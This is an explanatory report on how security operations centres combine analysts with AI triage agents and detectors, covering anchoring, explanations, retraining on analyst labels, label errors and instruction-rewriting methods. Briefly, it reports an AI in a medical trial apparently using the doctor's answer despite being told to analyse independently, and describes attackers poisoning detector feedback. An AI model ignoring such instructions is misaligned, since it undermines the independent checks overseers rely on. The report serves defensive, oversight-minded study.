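In a blind first verdict, the analyst records a judgement before the software reveals the AI's opinion, and can then revise it. The system keeps both human verdicts. The trial didn't test this procedure, because no analyst in the Control or Blind arm saw the agent's verdict. The 83 corrections are therefore an estimate of what analysts would say first, and some analysts might change their minds after reading the agent's rationale.

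Research outside security suggests that an AI's opinion influences people less when they form their own first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking people to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. In a study of AI summaries of product reviews, *First Impressions* (2026) found that the summaries influenced people most when they came first. People who had already read the customers' own reviews often didn't change their opinion.

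That stubbornness can also be harmful. In an experiment with 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's different answer by 42%. The analysis adjusted for who was right, so confident people were resisting good advice as well as bad.

In a medical trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. Seeing the AI's opinion first did, however, significantly raise scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. The AI alone scored at least as well as the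 doctors it helped, so they were often right to be swayed by it. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an earlier experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, also supported giving AI advice in a way that disrupts people's work as little as possible.

So a blind first verdict may not produce the best decision on each alert, but it records a human judgement that the AI hasn't influenced, which is useful for feedback even if the analyst later changes it. This argues for using it on a sample of alerts rather than all. At the controls' speed, reviewing 20 cleared emails would take about 48 minutes. The SOC should mix them with flagged ones, because an analyst who knows that a queue contains only cleared emails already knows the AI's verdict. A second person should also check any objections before the SOC uses them to change a detector, since the controls' error rate implies six or seven false objections among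 19 harmless emails.

The AI also needs to reach its verdict without seeing the analyst's. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but gave it the case and the answer in the same message. The transcripts suggest that it used the doctor's answer anyway. A SOC can avoid this by storing the AI's verdict before showing it the analyst's.

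### Who gains and who is misled

People with little experience of a task often gain the most from AI help. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 non-experts judge either suspicious emails or network traffic records, partly alone and partly with a language model. For traffic, recall rose from 59% to 75% with help, although the model alone reached only 50%. For emails, the share of phishing attempts caught rose from 91% to 94%. Each person judged only four or six items, and those who judged the traffic always worked alone first, so practice may explain some of their improvement.

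The participants, who were not experts, made more mistakes by ignoring the model's good advice than by following its bad advice. In 14 cases they kept a wrong answer although the model was right, and in eight they gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. In another 28 cases they corrected a wrong answer by adopting the model's.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students working unaided with 10 who could use a language model. For one legitimate email, 18% of the unaided students correctly said it wasn't phishing, compared with 88% of the aided students. The model's help was less reliable on hard questions about which defence suits which threat. The aided students also gave more similar answers, which is fine when the answers are right but makes a colleague less likely to notice a shared mistake. Because the groups were so small, the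 results only hint at how a model would affect professionals.

Experience gives some protection from bad advice, but probably less than managers hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

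In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. A background in AI made no clear difference. In the Microsoft trial, analysts with less than a year's experience had recall eight or nine points higher than more experienced analysts. Bono suggests that junior analysts do more of this work. If so, recent practice may matter more than seniority.

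Beck and colleagues had surveyed some participants' views on AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it favourably missed more of its errors and were less accurate overall. Across the study, participants caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. If analysts behave similarly, their corrections will overrepresent easily seen slips, and the AI will receive less feedback on its reasoning errors.

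Time pressure probably makes all this worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that when pathologists revised their estimates after seeing an AI's estimate, they gave it almost as much weight as their own, whether or not it improved their answer. They gave it more weight when they were short of time, as analysts with a long queue usually are.

### Explanations and confidence signals

A good explanation should make people more likely to accept right advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. But an explanation that makes them accept all advice can still raise accuracy. If an analyst working alone is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 95% of the time, an analyst who always agrees with the AI becomes 15 points more accurate but corrects none of the AI's mistakes.

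In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy, but they also made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, with no significant difference between right and wrong advice. People also followed the AI more when they could see that its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications agreed, although in this experiment agreement did not predict whether the AI was right. An analyst might likewise trust an agent more when it reports that three threat databases agree, even if all three copied the same entry.

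*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

The most direct test in security comes from Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation:

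| Style | Correct verdicts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| Counterfactual (what would have changed the AI's verdict) | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Novices tended to over-trust the written rationales, which were also the quickest to use. The counterfactuals let people test the AI's logic, for example by asking what it would conclude if the address weren't on a list of known threats, but they took the most mental effort. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, didn't test a condition without explanations and doesn't report accuracy separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The experiment therefore supports some explanation styles over others, but it can't show whether any helped people catch the AI's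 mistakes.

Analysts' preferences are a poor guide to whether an AI's explanations improve their verdicts. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That may be sensible when the evidence lets them catch the extra errors, but a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict would appeal to them for the same reasons.

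Explanations seem most useful when they make checking easier, as with the screenshots that analysts at the university SOC wanted. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Ease of checking may also help explain the Microsoft results. A rationale for a malicious verdict can include a suspicious link for the analyst to inspect, but the rationale for a harmless verdict is often that the agent found no sign of phishing, which the analyst can check only by repeating the whole search.

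Confidence signals can also mislead analysts. In the phishing task run by Tariq and colleagues, firm wording made the odds of a participant following the model about 4.8 times higher, and it persuaded people even when the answer was wrong. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found, in simulated SOC work, that the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could push analysts towards over-reliance or persistent scepticism.

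A number is better than a tone of voice if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the alerts marked "90% likely to be harmless" really are harmless. Even then, the analyst needs to know what to do with it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive the answer from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If *p* is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless investigation. Escalation is the cheaper choice when:

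*p* ≥ cost of needless investigation ÷ (cost of needless investigation + cost of missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 1 in 11 chance of an attack, or about 9%. An analyst should then escalate an alert that the AI scores as 90% likely to be harmless, although most people would find that figure reassuring. If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. Chowdhury and Tanvir also report that badly presented confidence scores increase missed attacks, but they tested this in a simulation with no human analysts. The simulation assumed that such scores would make people escalate only above 70%, so the result mostly follows from that assumption. The threshold formula doesn't depend on the assumption, and a SOC could use the formula to display "escalate" or "close" alongside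 the probability.

### Whether skill lasts when the help is withdrawn

Blind verdicts are only useful while analysts can still judge alerts without the AI. The security evidence on whether they keep that ability is limited but fairly encouraging. In the study by Tariq and colleagues, some of the participants who judged phishing emails worked with the model first and then alone, and their accuracy continued to improve. Tariq and colleagues suggest that the model taught them what to look for. But these participants judged only three emails alone, immediately after working with the model, so the result is weak evidence of how analysts would perform alone after a year of assisted work.

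Studies of other tasks are less encouraging. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, could then ask an AI for help, and finally worked without it. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI helped people judge news items at the time, but they later became worse at spotting fake items on their own, while their ability to recognise real news stayed stable. If a SOC followed the same pattern, its analysts would still close harmless alerts correctly but miss more attacks, and its agreement figures would barely change.

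Evidence from professionals at work is scarcer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a colonoscopy study which found that doctors' unaided detection declined after they had worked with AI. The paper also notes that a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or patient mix, or from wider trends.

The paper proposes a better test, which would suit a SOC well. Researchers would measure people's skill before introducing the AI, give it to randomly chosen teams at different times, and periodically take it away to see how many errors people detect alone. During the sessions without AI, a SOC could plant records of past attacks against it among ordinary alerts, since it already knows the right answers. It would need to choose attacks that the current analysts haven't worked on, or it would be testing their memory.

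## Retraining a detector on analysts' labels

When a SOC retrains a model on its analysts' dispositions, each disposition becomes a label, the answer the model should learn to give for similar alerts. The cycle usually has six steps:

1. Score: the current model gives each new event a number, which is higher the more the event resembles an attack.
2. Choose: a selection rule picks the events that analysts will see.
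3. Label: analysts judge those events and record their dispositions.
4. Retrain: a training program adjusts the model to fit the new labels, often together with older ones.
5. Test: the SOC compares the new model with the old one on alerts whose answers it knows.
6. Deploy: the new model replaces the old one and starts scoring events.

The new scores then determine which events analysts see next, so a mistake in one round can distort the labels in later rounds.

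### Choosing which events to label

Labels are hard to get because few people can supply them. As MIT News pointed out in 2016, an ordinary worker on a crowdsourcing site can't recognise data theft in a log. In malware detection, *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical analyst's capacity at about 80 samples a day.

Active learning aims to use this limited time on the cases from which the model would learn most. The classic rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the most ambiguous events, those with the smallest |*s* − *θ*|, where *s* is an event's score and *θ* is the threshold at which the model flags it. One more label on an event far above the threshold will probably change the model little, but a label on a borderline event may change how it treats similar events.

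Most borderline events in a SOC are harmless, though, and analysts also need to see the likely attacks. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) therefore splits the labels equally between the events nearest the threshold and those with the highest scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, analysts can label four events, and the scores are 0.97, 0.90, 0.72, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.04. The rule picks 0.97 and 0.90 as the highest scores, and 0.62 and 0.55 as the nearest to the threshold. Analysts would not see the event that scored 0.04, even if it were an attack.

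### AI2, the 2016 example

Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues built AI2, the best-known early system of this kind, at MIT and a start-up called PatternEx, and described it in *AI 2* (2016). Each day it summarised every user's behaviour on a large website in 24 numbers, such as money spent or whether the user had changed address. It then used three statistical methods that needed no labels to look for unusual users.

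Unusual behaviour is often innocent, so AI2 also trained a second model on analysts' labels. Half of the *k* users it showed analysts each day had the highest scores for unusualness, which gave it a chance to discover new kinds of attack. The other half had the highest scores from the second model, which used what it had learned from earlier labels. AI2 then retrained the second model on all the labels collected so far.

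With *k* set at 200, the share of attacks caught developed like this:

| Week | Unusualness alone | AI2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 26% | 22% |
| 6 | 17% | 46% |
| 9 | 39% | 81% |
| 12 | 8% | 87% |

The much-quoted detection rates of 87% for AI2 and 8% for the older method come from the final week, when the older method did unusually badly. The full 12 weeks give a fairer comparison. With analysts reviewing 100 users a day, AI2 caught 143 of 318 attacks and the older method caught 42. Starting AI2 with 28 days of earlier labels raised its total to 211.

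These results came from replaying old logs, using the record of reported attacks in place of analysts' answers. The simulated analysts were therefore never late, tired or inconsistent. Unreported attacks counted as legitimate activity in both training and the final score. The paper's examples of attacks are mostly fraud, such as purchases with stolen cards, which may leave clearer patterns than an intruder moving quietly through a network.

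### What has changed since AI2

Google has run a similar loop on its own systems for several years. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google detects reverse shells, commands that make a victim's computer connect to an intruder and accept instructions. A deliberately loose rule reduces 250 billion log events a day to about 70,000. A small model then scores these and passes on about five a day. After the system merges duplicates, roughly one ticket remains every two days.

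Google avoids AI2's slow start by having a language model write 20,000 example commands, half of them malicious, before training the detector on any tickets. Google then retrains the detector every day on these examples and on analysts' verdicts. A verdict's weight falls steadily to zero over 180 days, so old conditions gradually stop affecting the detector.

Unlike AI2, Google's system shows analysts only the highest-scoring events. Momeni and colleagues argue that because attacks are so rare, a model can still learn from the ones it is confident about. Showing only these events saves analysts' time, but it gives the model little chance to learn about attacks it scores low.

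They also compared a fixed model with a retrained one on a year of commands:

| | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 43 | 53 |
| False alarms | 107 | 30 |

The retrained model caught all 43 attacks that the fixed model caught. This result is the strongest evidence here that analysts' labels can improve a working detector, although it covers one type of attack at one company with expert staff. Google's long-running chart of live performance is less informative because it shows only precision, calculated over the latest 100 tickets, which take about seven months to accumulate at the rate for reverse shells.

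*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that learns from analysts without frequent retraining. The model receives a running summary of how analysts have recently handled similar alerts. If they have just escalated several alerts about one user account, the next alert about that account immediately scores higher. Over six months the system closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. But the model learns to predict whether an analyst would open an investigation, so if analysts habitually dismiss some kind of attack, it will learn to do the same. A mistaken closure can also immediately affect the score of the next similar alert, before any retraining test could catch the mistake.

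Other researchers have changed what analysts label. According to the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, the DeepCASE system groups similar sequences of alerts so that analysts label each group only once, which cut the workload by about 90%. One wrong label then affects the whole group. Newer "learning to defer" methods train the model to identify which alerts to leave to a person, but the main example in the survey used simulated analysts.

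### What retraining can lose

A retrained model can catch more attacks overall while missing some that it used to catch. Ndichu and Ozawa measured this on a public collection of network alerts, where the task was to find alerts marked as important, whether or not they were attacks. They compared a fixed model with versions retrained on 2,000 labels chosen in different ways:

| Alerts chosen for labelling | Recall | False alarms per million unimportant alerts | Earlier detections lost |
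|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed model) | 36% | 1,688 | – |
| Half nearest the threshold, half highest-scoring | 40% | 4,241 | 2,328 |
| Nearest the threshold only | 41% | 3,894 | 2,333 |
| Highest-scoring only | 50% | 4,747 | 1,224 |
| Random | 70% | 10,081 | 1,011 |

With the half-and-half rule, the retrained model found 3,000 important alerts that the fixed model had missed, but lost 40% of the fixed model's detections, so overall recall rose only from 36% to 40%. Recall rose from 18% to 32% on types of alert that were absent from the original training data, but fell from 52% to 47% on familiar types.

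One likely reason is that each update used only the latest batch of labels. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting, and a common remedy is to mix stored older examples into each update. Google's detector, which kept all its earlier detections, retrains on its original examples every day.

The table also gives little support to active learning's selection rules. Random selection found a far larger number of important alerts, though with more than twice as many false alarms. The versions made different trade-offs, so the table doesn't show which is best overall, but a SOC can't assume that active learning will beat a random sample on its own alerts.

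### Label errors when attacks are rare

All these experiments assumed labels that were correct or nearly so. Real analysts make mistakes, and the rarity of attacks magnifies the effect. Suppose 10,000 alerts include 10 attacks, and analysts mislabel 1% of the harmless alerts and 10% of the attacks:

- harmless alerts labelled malicious: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
- attacks labelled malicious: 0.90 × 10 = 9
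- all alerts labelled malicious: about 109, of which 9 (8%) are right

The analysts labelled 99% of the alerts correctly, but more than nine in ten of the alerts they labelled as attacks were harmless, so the model would learn what an attack looks like from mostly wrong examples. Only one of the roughly 9,900 alerts they labelled "harmless" was an attack, but it made up a tenth of all the attacks.

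Attacks are so rare that many programs, including Google's, give malicious examples extra weight until the two classes count equally, which makes the problem worse. In this example, each malicious label would count about 91 times as much as a harmless one, and the 100 mistaken labels would carry 46% of the total weight. Google's thousands of artificial attack examples should dilute such mistakes, but a SOC that trains only on its own dispositions lacks that protection.

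### Which problems more data can cure

Whether collecting more labels helps depends on why the existing ones are wrong.

| Problem | Example | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | An analyst clicks the wrong code | Yes, if there are enough real attacks |
| Systematic error | The whole team dismisses one kind of attack | No, it reinforces the mistake |
| Disagreement | Two analysts apply different standards to the same tool | It shows how the team is split, but not who is right |
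| Late discovery | An alert closed in March turns out in June to have been a break-in | No, the SOC has to wait and correct the label |
| Changed environment | Staff start using a program that only intruders used before | Only recent data helps |

Random errors are less harmful than the 8% suggests. Let *p* be the true probability that a certain kind of alert is an attack, and *q* the probability that an analyst labels it malicious. With the error rates above:

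*q* = 0.90*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.01 + 0.89*p*

A higher *p* always gives a higher *q*, so a model with enough data can rank alerts correctly despite the errors. However, it needs many attacks to do so, and with only nine real examples among 109, a flexible model may memorise the mistakes.

Systematic labeling errors change how the model ranks alerts because they affect some kinds of alert more than others. If analysts label every network tunnel from a payroll server harmless, a million more such labels will make the model classify those tunnels as harmless with greater confidence. Verdicts influenced by the AI can cause the same problem, because the errors then occur on the kinds of alert the model already misclassifies.

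Other software can also shape analysts' verdicts. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, studied 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled and found that the category assigned by the SIEM almost reproduced the analysts' verdicts. Given one alert labelled as a threat and one labelled benign, ranking them by category would be correct about 99.5% of the time.

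Analysts' verdicts may agree with the categories because the categories are very good. But analysts may also defer to the categories, or engineers may have based them on earlier verdicts, and in either case the agreement is weak evidence that the categories are good. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking whether the categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule. A SOC could also have analysts judge a sample of alerts with the category hidden.

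Analysts can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. *REFINE* (2026), which describes a triage system from Baidu and East China Normal University, notes that triage depends on an organisation's changing priorities and on analysts' attitudes to risk. One analyst may escalate a password-testing tool on a developer's laptop while another lets it pass. Averaging their labels produces a model with no clear policy, so a manager needs to set the standard first.

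Discoveries often come late because a SOC labels its alerts at different speeds. Sophos immediately labels alerts benign if analysts don't investigate them, but generally labels investigated alerts after the incident is over. Very recent training data will therefore contain many benign labels and few malicious ones. Some of the benign labels may also turn out to be wrong, as with the scans that the supercomputing centre ignored a month before the same intruder broke in.

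A label that was correct when an analyst assigned it can be misleading a year later if the environment has changed. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) describes this problem at Microsoft's cloud service, where engineers constantly release new code and create or remove machines. Some systems monitor a model's scores and retrain the model when the scores shift suddenly. However, a shift may only mean that the mix of alerts has changed, and a known attack technique may become normal office practice without affecting the scores.

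### Remedies and their costs

**Repeat labelling** adds little work if the SOC applies it selectively. In the example with 109 malicious labels, a second analyst could check only those alerts, about 1% of the total. If the second analyst makes errors at the same rates as the first, but independently, about one of the 100 false labels and eight of the nine true ones will remain, and the share of malicious labels that are correct will rise from 8% to 89%.

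This remedy works less well when analysts share the same mistaken beliefs. If half of the false labels come from a misunderstanding common to the whole team, about 50 will pass the second check, and only 14% of the remaining malicious labels will be right. The second check also can't find the attack that the first analyst labelled harmless, because that would mean reviewing the other 9,891 alerts.

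**Noise-aware training** corrects for labeling errors mathematically. If the SOC knows its error rates, it can reverse the formula above to estimate *p* as (*q* − 0.01) ÷ 0.89. This takes no analyst time once the rates are known, but small mistakes in the rates can distort the estimate. If analysts mislabel 2% of harmless alerts and the formula uses 1%, a completely harmless kind of alert will get an estimated 1.1% chance of being an attack, 11 times the average for all alerts in the example. Measuring the error rates also requires a set of alerts with trustworthy answers, and the correction does not fix an error confined to one kind of alert unless somebody already knows about it.

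**Delaying labels** allows time to find mistakes in them. Amalapuram and colleagues keep new samples out of the model's store of older examples for a fixed period because malware labels often change after the first verdict. This slows the model's learning about new attacks. In a SOC, the delay helps only if somebody corrects the old dispositions when an investigation shows they were wrong.

*ADAPT* (2025) proposes filling the gap with pseudo-labels, the model's own guesses about new samples. These are available immediately and take almost no work to produce, but Amalapuram and colleagues warn that training a model on its own wrong guesses can reinforce its mistakes.

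**A trusted test set** is a collection of alerts with carefully checked answers that the SOC never uses for training. It is the most important of these remedies because it can reveal failures in all the others. The main difficulty is finding enough attacks, and Siva Kumar and colleagues describe several sources:

| Source of attacks | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| Invented log entries | May not resemble a real attack |
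| Common attack tools run by the SOC's own engineers | A detector may learn to recognise the tool instead of the behaviour |
| Findings from other security products | Available only where the products overlap |
| Honeypots, machines set up to attract intruders | Mostly attract simple, opportunistic attacks |
| Red teams, staff who imitate real attackers | Expensive and infrequent |

They consider red teams the best source, but exercises typically happened only every four months, and matching the team's notes to the logs took a lot of time.

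A small test set can also hide a high miss rate. If a detector catches all 20 attacks in a set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Catching all 60 attacks in a larger set would lower the limit to about 5%, and catching all of about 300 would lower it to 1%. The attacks also need to be varied, since catching 300 copies of one technique is little evidence that the detector would catch another. The SOC should test only on alerts later than the training data. Ndichu and colleagues cite research by Pendlebury and others showing that mixing the dates inflates results.

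Ndichu and Ozawa tested an automatic check called Guard, which rejects an update if it lowers recall or adds false alarms on past labelled alerts. On the network alerts described above, Guard rejected all 71 proposed updates, so the model lost no earlier detections but also didn't improve. The process used 3,550 labels, or 44 days of an analyst's work at 80 labels a day. On a different collection, Guard accepted seven of 15 updates and cut false alarms by 10%, but the model still lost two earlier detections. Guard checks only totals, and past alerts can't fully predict future ones. An engineer should therefore also look at the individual attacks that the old model caught and the new one misses.

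**Staged release** limits the damage from an update that passes its tests but fails in practice. The SOC first runs the new model alongside the old one without acting on the new model's verdicts, then uses it for a small share of alerts. This takes extra computing power and delays improvements. It exposes a flood of false alarms much more reliably than it exposes missed attacks. The supercomputing centre's alerts revealed three attacks in 578 days, so a two-week trial would have only about a 7% chance of including one. Reviewing the alerts that the old model would flag and the new one would drop is more informative.

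**Rollback** means returning to an earlier model. The SOC has to keep the old model, its threshold and a record of which labels trained each version. It also has to remove the bad labels, or the next retraining will bring the fault back. It should then use the restored model to rescore the alerts that arrived while the faulty one was running, since the faulty model may have closed some that were attacks. Rollback also discards whatever the newer model had correctly learned.

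### Deliberate contamination

Attackers may try to influence what a detector learns by generating activity that affects the examples it sees, or by gaining access to an account that submits feedback and changing the labels directly. Collecting more data won't reliably solve this, because the attacker may be supplying some of it. Ordinary noise-aware training may not help either if it assumes errors are accidental.

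A SOC can reduce the risk by verifying who submitted each label and limiting how much any one account, customer or short period can change the model. It should also keep the trusted test set out of reach of the feedback system and investigate sudden changes in how analysts label one kind of activity. These limits also slow honest corrections. Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of alert filters in real use seldom report defences against deliberate manipulation, so there is little evidence of how well such measures work in a SOC.

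### A commercial loop

CrowdStrike, a security company, describes its version in *Inside the Human-AI Feedback Loop Powering CrowdStrike's Agentic Security*. Its analysts monitor customers' systems, and whenever they triage, escalate or resolve something, their action helps train the models behind its AI agent, Charlotte AI. They also record their reasons, including which signals mattered, and score the agent's decisions during real intrusions. The company uses these scores to correct the agent and notice when its accuracy declines. In what CrowdStrike calls an "accuracy flywheel", the agent takes over simple cases, so analysts spend more time on difficult ones and produce more useful labels.

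The design improves on that of many SOCs, which store only a closure code, because CrowdStrike collects reasons from specialists who see attacks at many organisations. But its main figure, 98% triage accuracy, measures how often the agent's decisions match those of the company's own analysts, according to a footnote. When attacks are rare, such agreement is weak evidence that the agent catches them. The same team also supplies both the training labels and the decisions used to score the agent, so the agent would score higher by copying the team's mistakes.

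CrowdStrike also cites a perfect detection score in a 2025 evaluation by MITRE, a non-profit that tests security products against simulated attacks. This score is better evidence about detection because it doesn't depend on agreement with CrowdStrike's analysts, but it covers the whole platform, so it can't show what the feedback contributed.

In its account, CrowdStrike gives no recall for Charlotte AI's triage and no error rate for the analysts' labels. It doesn't say whether analysts had seen the agent's verdict before giving their own, how many previously detected attacks the agent misses after an update, or how often the company has had to withdraw an update. It also doesn't compare a retrained agent with one that wasn't retrained, so the claim that every analyst decision improves the agent remains untested. A customer could ask CrowdStrike to run last year's agent and the current one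 on the same set of verified attacks and harmless alerts, and to list every attack that only the older one caught.

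## Rewriting an AI agent's instructions from analysts' decisions

Editing a language-model agent's instructions can change its behaviour without changing the model. Software sends the model these instructions with each alert, telling it how to investigate and when to close, so any edit takes effect on the next alert. An engineer can compare the new version with the old one and restore the old one if the new one fails. Analysts at the university SOC rewrote such instructions by hand, but a language model can also rewrite them using the dispositions that analysts already record.

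### Two general methods

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves instructions by trial and error. The program runs the current version on a few examples, then a language model reads the transcripts, scores and any written comments and proposes a revision. If the revision does better on those examples, the program scores it on a separate validation set. It keeps every version that does best on at least one validation example, even if its average is lower, because it may contain an idea worth building on. On six general tasks, none of them alert triage, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53% to 65%.

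*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ACE, that lets the instructions accumulate instead. One model call attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into short entries for a "playbook". Ordinary code adds the entries, merges near-duplicates and counts how often each one helped or harmed. No model rewrites the whole document, because a rewrite can delete most of its contents. In one run of an earlier method, a rewrite shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

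Both methods usually optimize for average score, which is risky for triage because missing a few rare threats barely lowers the average.

### How REFINE revises a triage document

The triage system described in *REFINE* borrows from GEPA but makes recall a condition that the instructions must meet. It writes a separate document for each type of alert, covering core principles, a triage strategy, lessons from experience and edge cases. The process has six steps:

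1. Initial instructions: a language model reads 100 past alerts with their dispositions and writes a first version.
2. Priority for missed threats: the agent triages alerts with the current version, and the program picks five for study. Threats that the agent dismissed come first, then harmless alerts it escalated, then alerts it got right.
3. Repeated revision: a model reads the agent's reasoning on those five alerts and revises the instructions up to three times. A revision survives only if recall on the five doesn't fall and either recall or accuracy improves.
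4. Recall gate: a version that catches every threat among its five alerts goes on to a test on all 100. When the computing budget runs out, the program selects the most accurate version with a recall of 1.0, meaning that it missed none of the threats among the 100.
5. Return to human triage: if no version passes, the SOC deploys none of them and analysts keep handling that type of alert.
6. Renewal: after deployment, people check a sample of the alerts the agent has closed. A missed threat or a marked drop in accuracy restarts the process with recent alerts.

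One published run used 100 past alerts about programs trying to access stored Windows login credentials. Eight of the alerts were threats.

| Change to the instructions | Accuracy | Threats caught (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 56% | 8 |
| Exempts programs that show four signs of being trustworthy | 86% | 6 |
| Revises that exemption after studying five alerts | 21% | 8 |
| Returns to the first version and puts behaviour ahead of single clues | 91% | 7 |
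| Refines how to judge a program's identity | 94% | 7 |
| Tightens the identity condition (selected) | 91% | 8 |

The version in the third row handled all five of its alerts correctly but escalated nearly everything else, so it was essential to test on the full hundred. The 94% version would have been chosen on accuracy alone, but the gate rejected it for dismissing one threat, a program with a valid signature and missing identity information.

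The choice between the last two versions therefore depended on the disposition of a single alert. If an analyst had mistakenly closed that alert as harmless, the 94% version would have scored 95% and passed the gate, and the SOC would have deployed instructions to dismiss such programs.

The rewriting model's prompt requires every exemption to state where it applies and where it doesn't, and forbids the model to store fixed lists of trusted addresses or programs. These sensible precautions partly make up for dispositions that don't record scope, although the model has to guess the scope from the alerts it receives.

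### Results on later alerts

*REFINE* reports a test at a large company's SOC on four types of alert. For each type, the methods learned from 100 past alerts and then triaged 150 later ones. GEPA and ACE used the same language model and computing budget but had no recall gate. The table shows recall on the later alerts, with accuracy in brackets, averaged over three runs:

| Alert type | Agent without added instructions | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
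|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 97.7% (49.0%) | 84.7% (72.7%) | 84.3% (71.7%) | 100% (63.0%) |
| Suspicious processes | 77.3% (72.0%) | 49.0% (73.0%) | 58.0% (75.3%) | 80.7% (77.7%) |
| Credential theft | 82.7% (54.7%) | 49.0% (87.3%) | 91.7% (81.7%) | 100% (53.7%) |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 100% (88.7%) | 93.3% (98.7%) | 100% (99.0%) | 100% (98.3%) |

GEPA made the agent more accurate on all four types of alert but also made it miss more threats on each. ACE did the same on two of them. A manager who tracked only agreement with analysts would have recorded steady improvement even though the feedback was making detection worse.

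REFINE avoided this, but on suspicious processes it did only slightly better than the agent without added instructions. Although every REFINE version had caught all 40 threats of this type among the past alerts, REFINE missed an average of about 12 of the 60 threats here, compared with 14 for the agent without added instructions, 25 for ACE and 31 for GEPA.

High recall also meant that analysts spent more time reviewing harmless alerts. The published figures imply that REFINE closed about a third of the harmless phishing alerts, half of the harmless credential alerts, three quarters of the harmless process alerts and nearly all the harmless alerts of the fourth type.

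The agent's accuracy on credential theft fell from 90.7% on past alerts to 53.7% on later ones. The company had installed new security tools and its employees had started using new applications, so 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the past alerts. The agent correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones. Leaving a harmless alert open is the safer error, since an unfamiliar program that touches login credentials probably should be checked, but it still left analysts with about 69 of the 131 harmless alerts.

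### How much the gate contributed

The gate alone doesn't explain REFINE's advantage. In *REFINE*, the researchers also applied the same gate to the versions ACE had produced, and no phishing version passed. Some versions for suspicious processes did pass, but their average recall on later alerts was 57.5%, no better than ACE's result without the gate. Passing a test on past alerts is therefore weak protection by itself.

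REFINE favours caution throughout its search, and that may matter more than the final check. When the researchers removed either the initial instructions or the priority for missed threats, no run produced a version that passed. But they tested this on only one type of alert and measured results only on past alerts, so the experiment can't show which part improved later recall.

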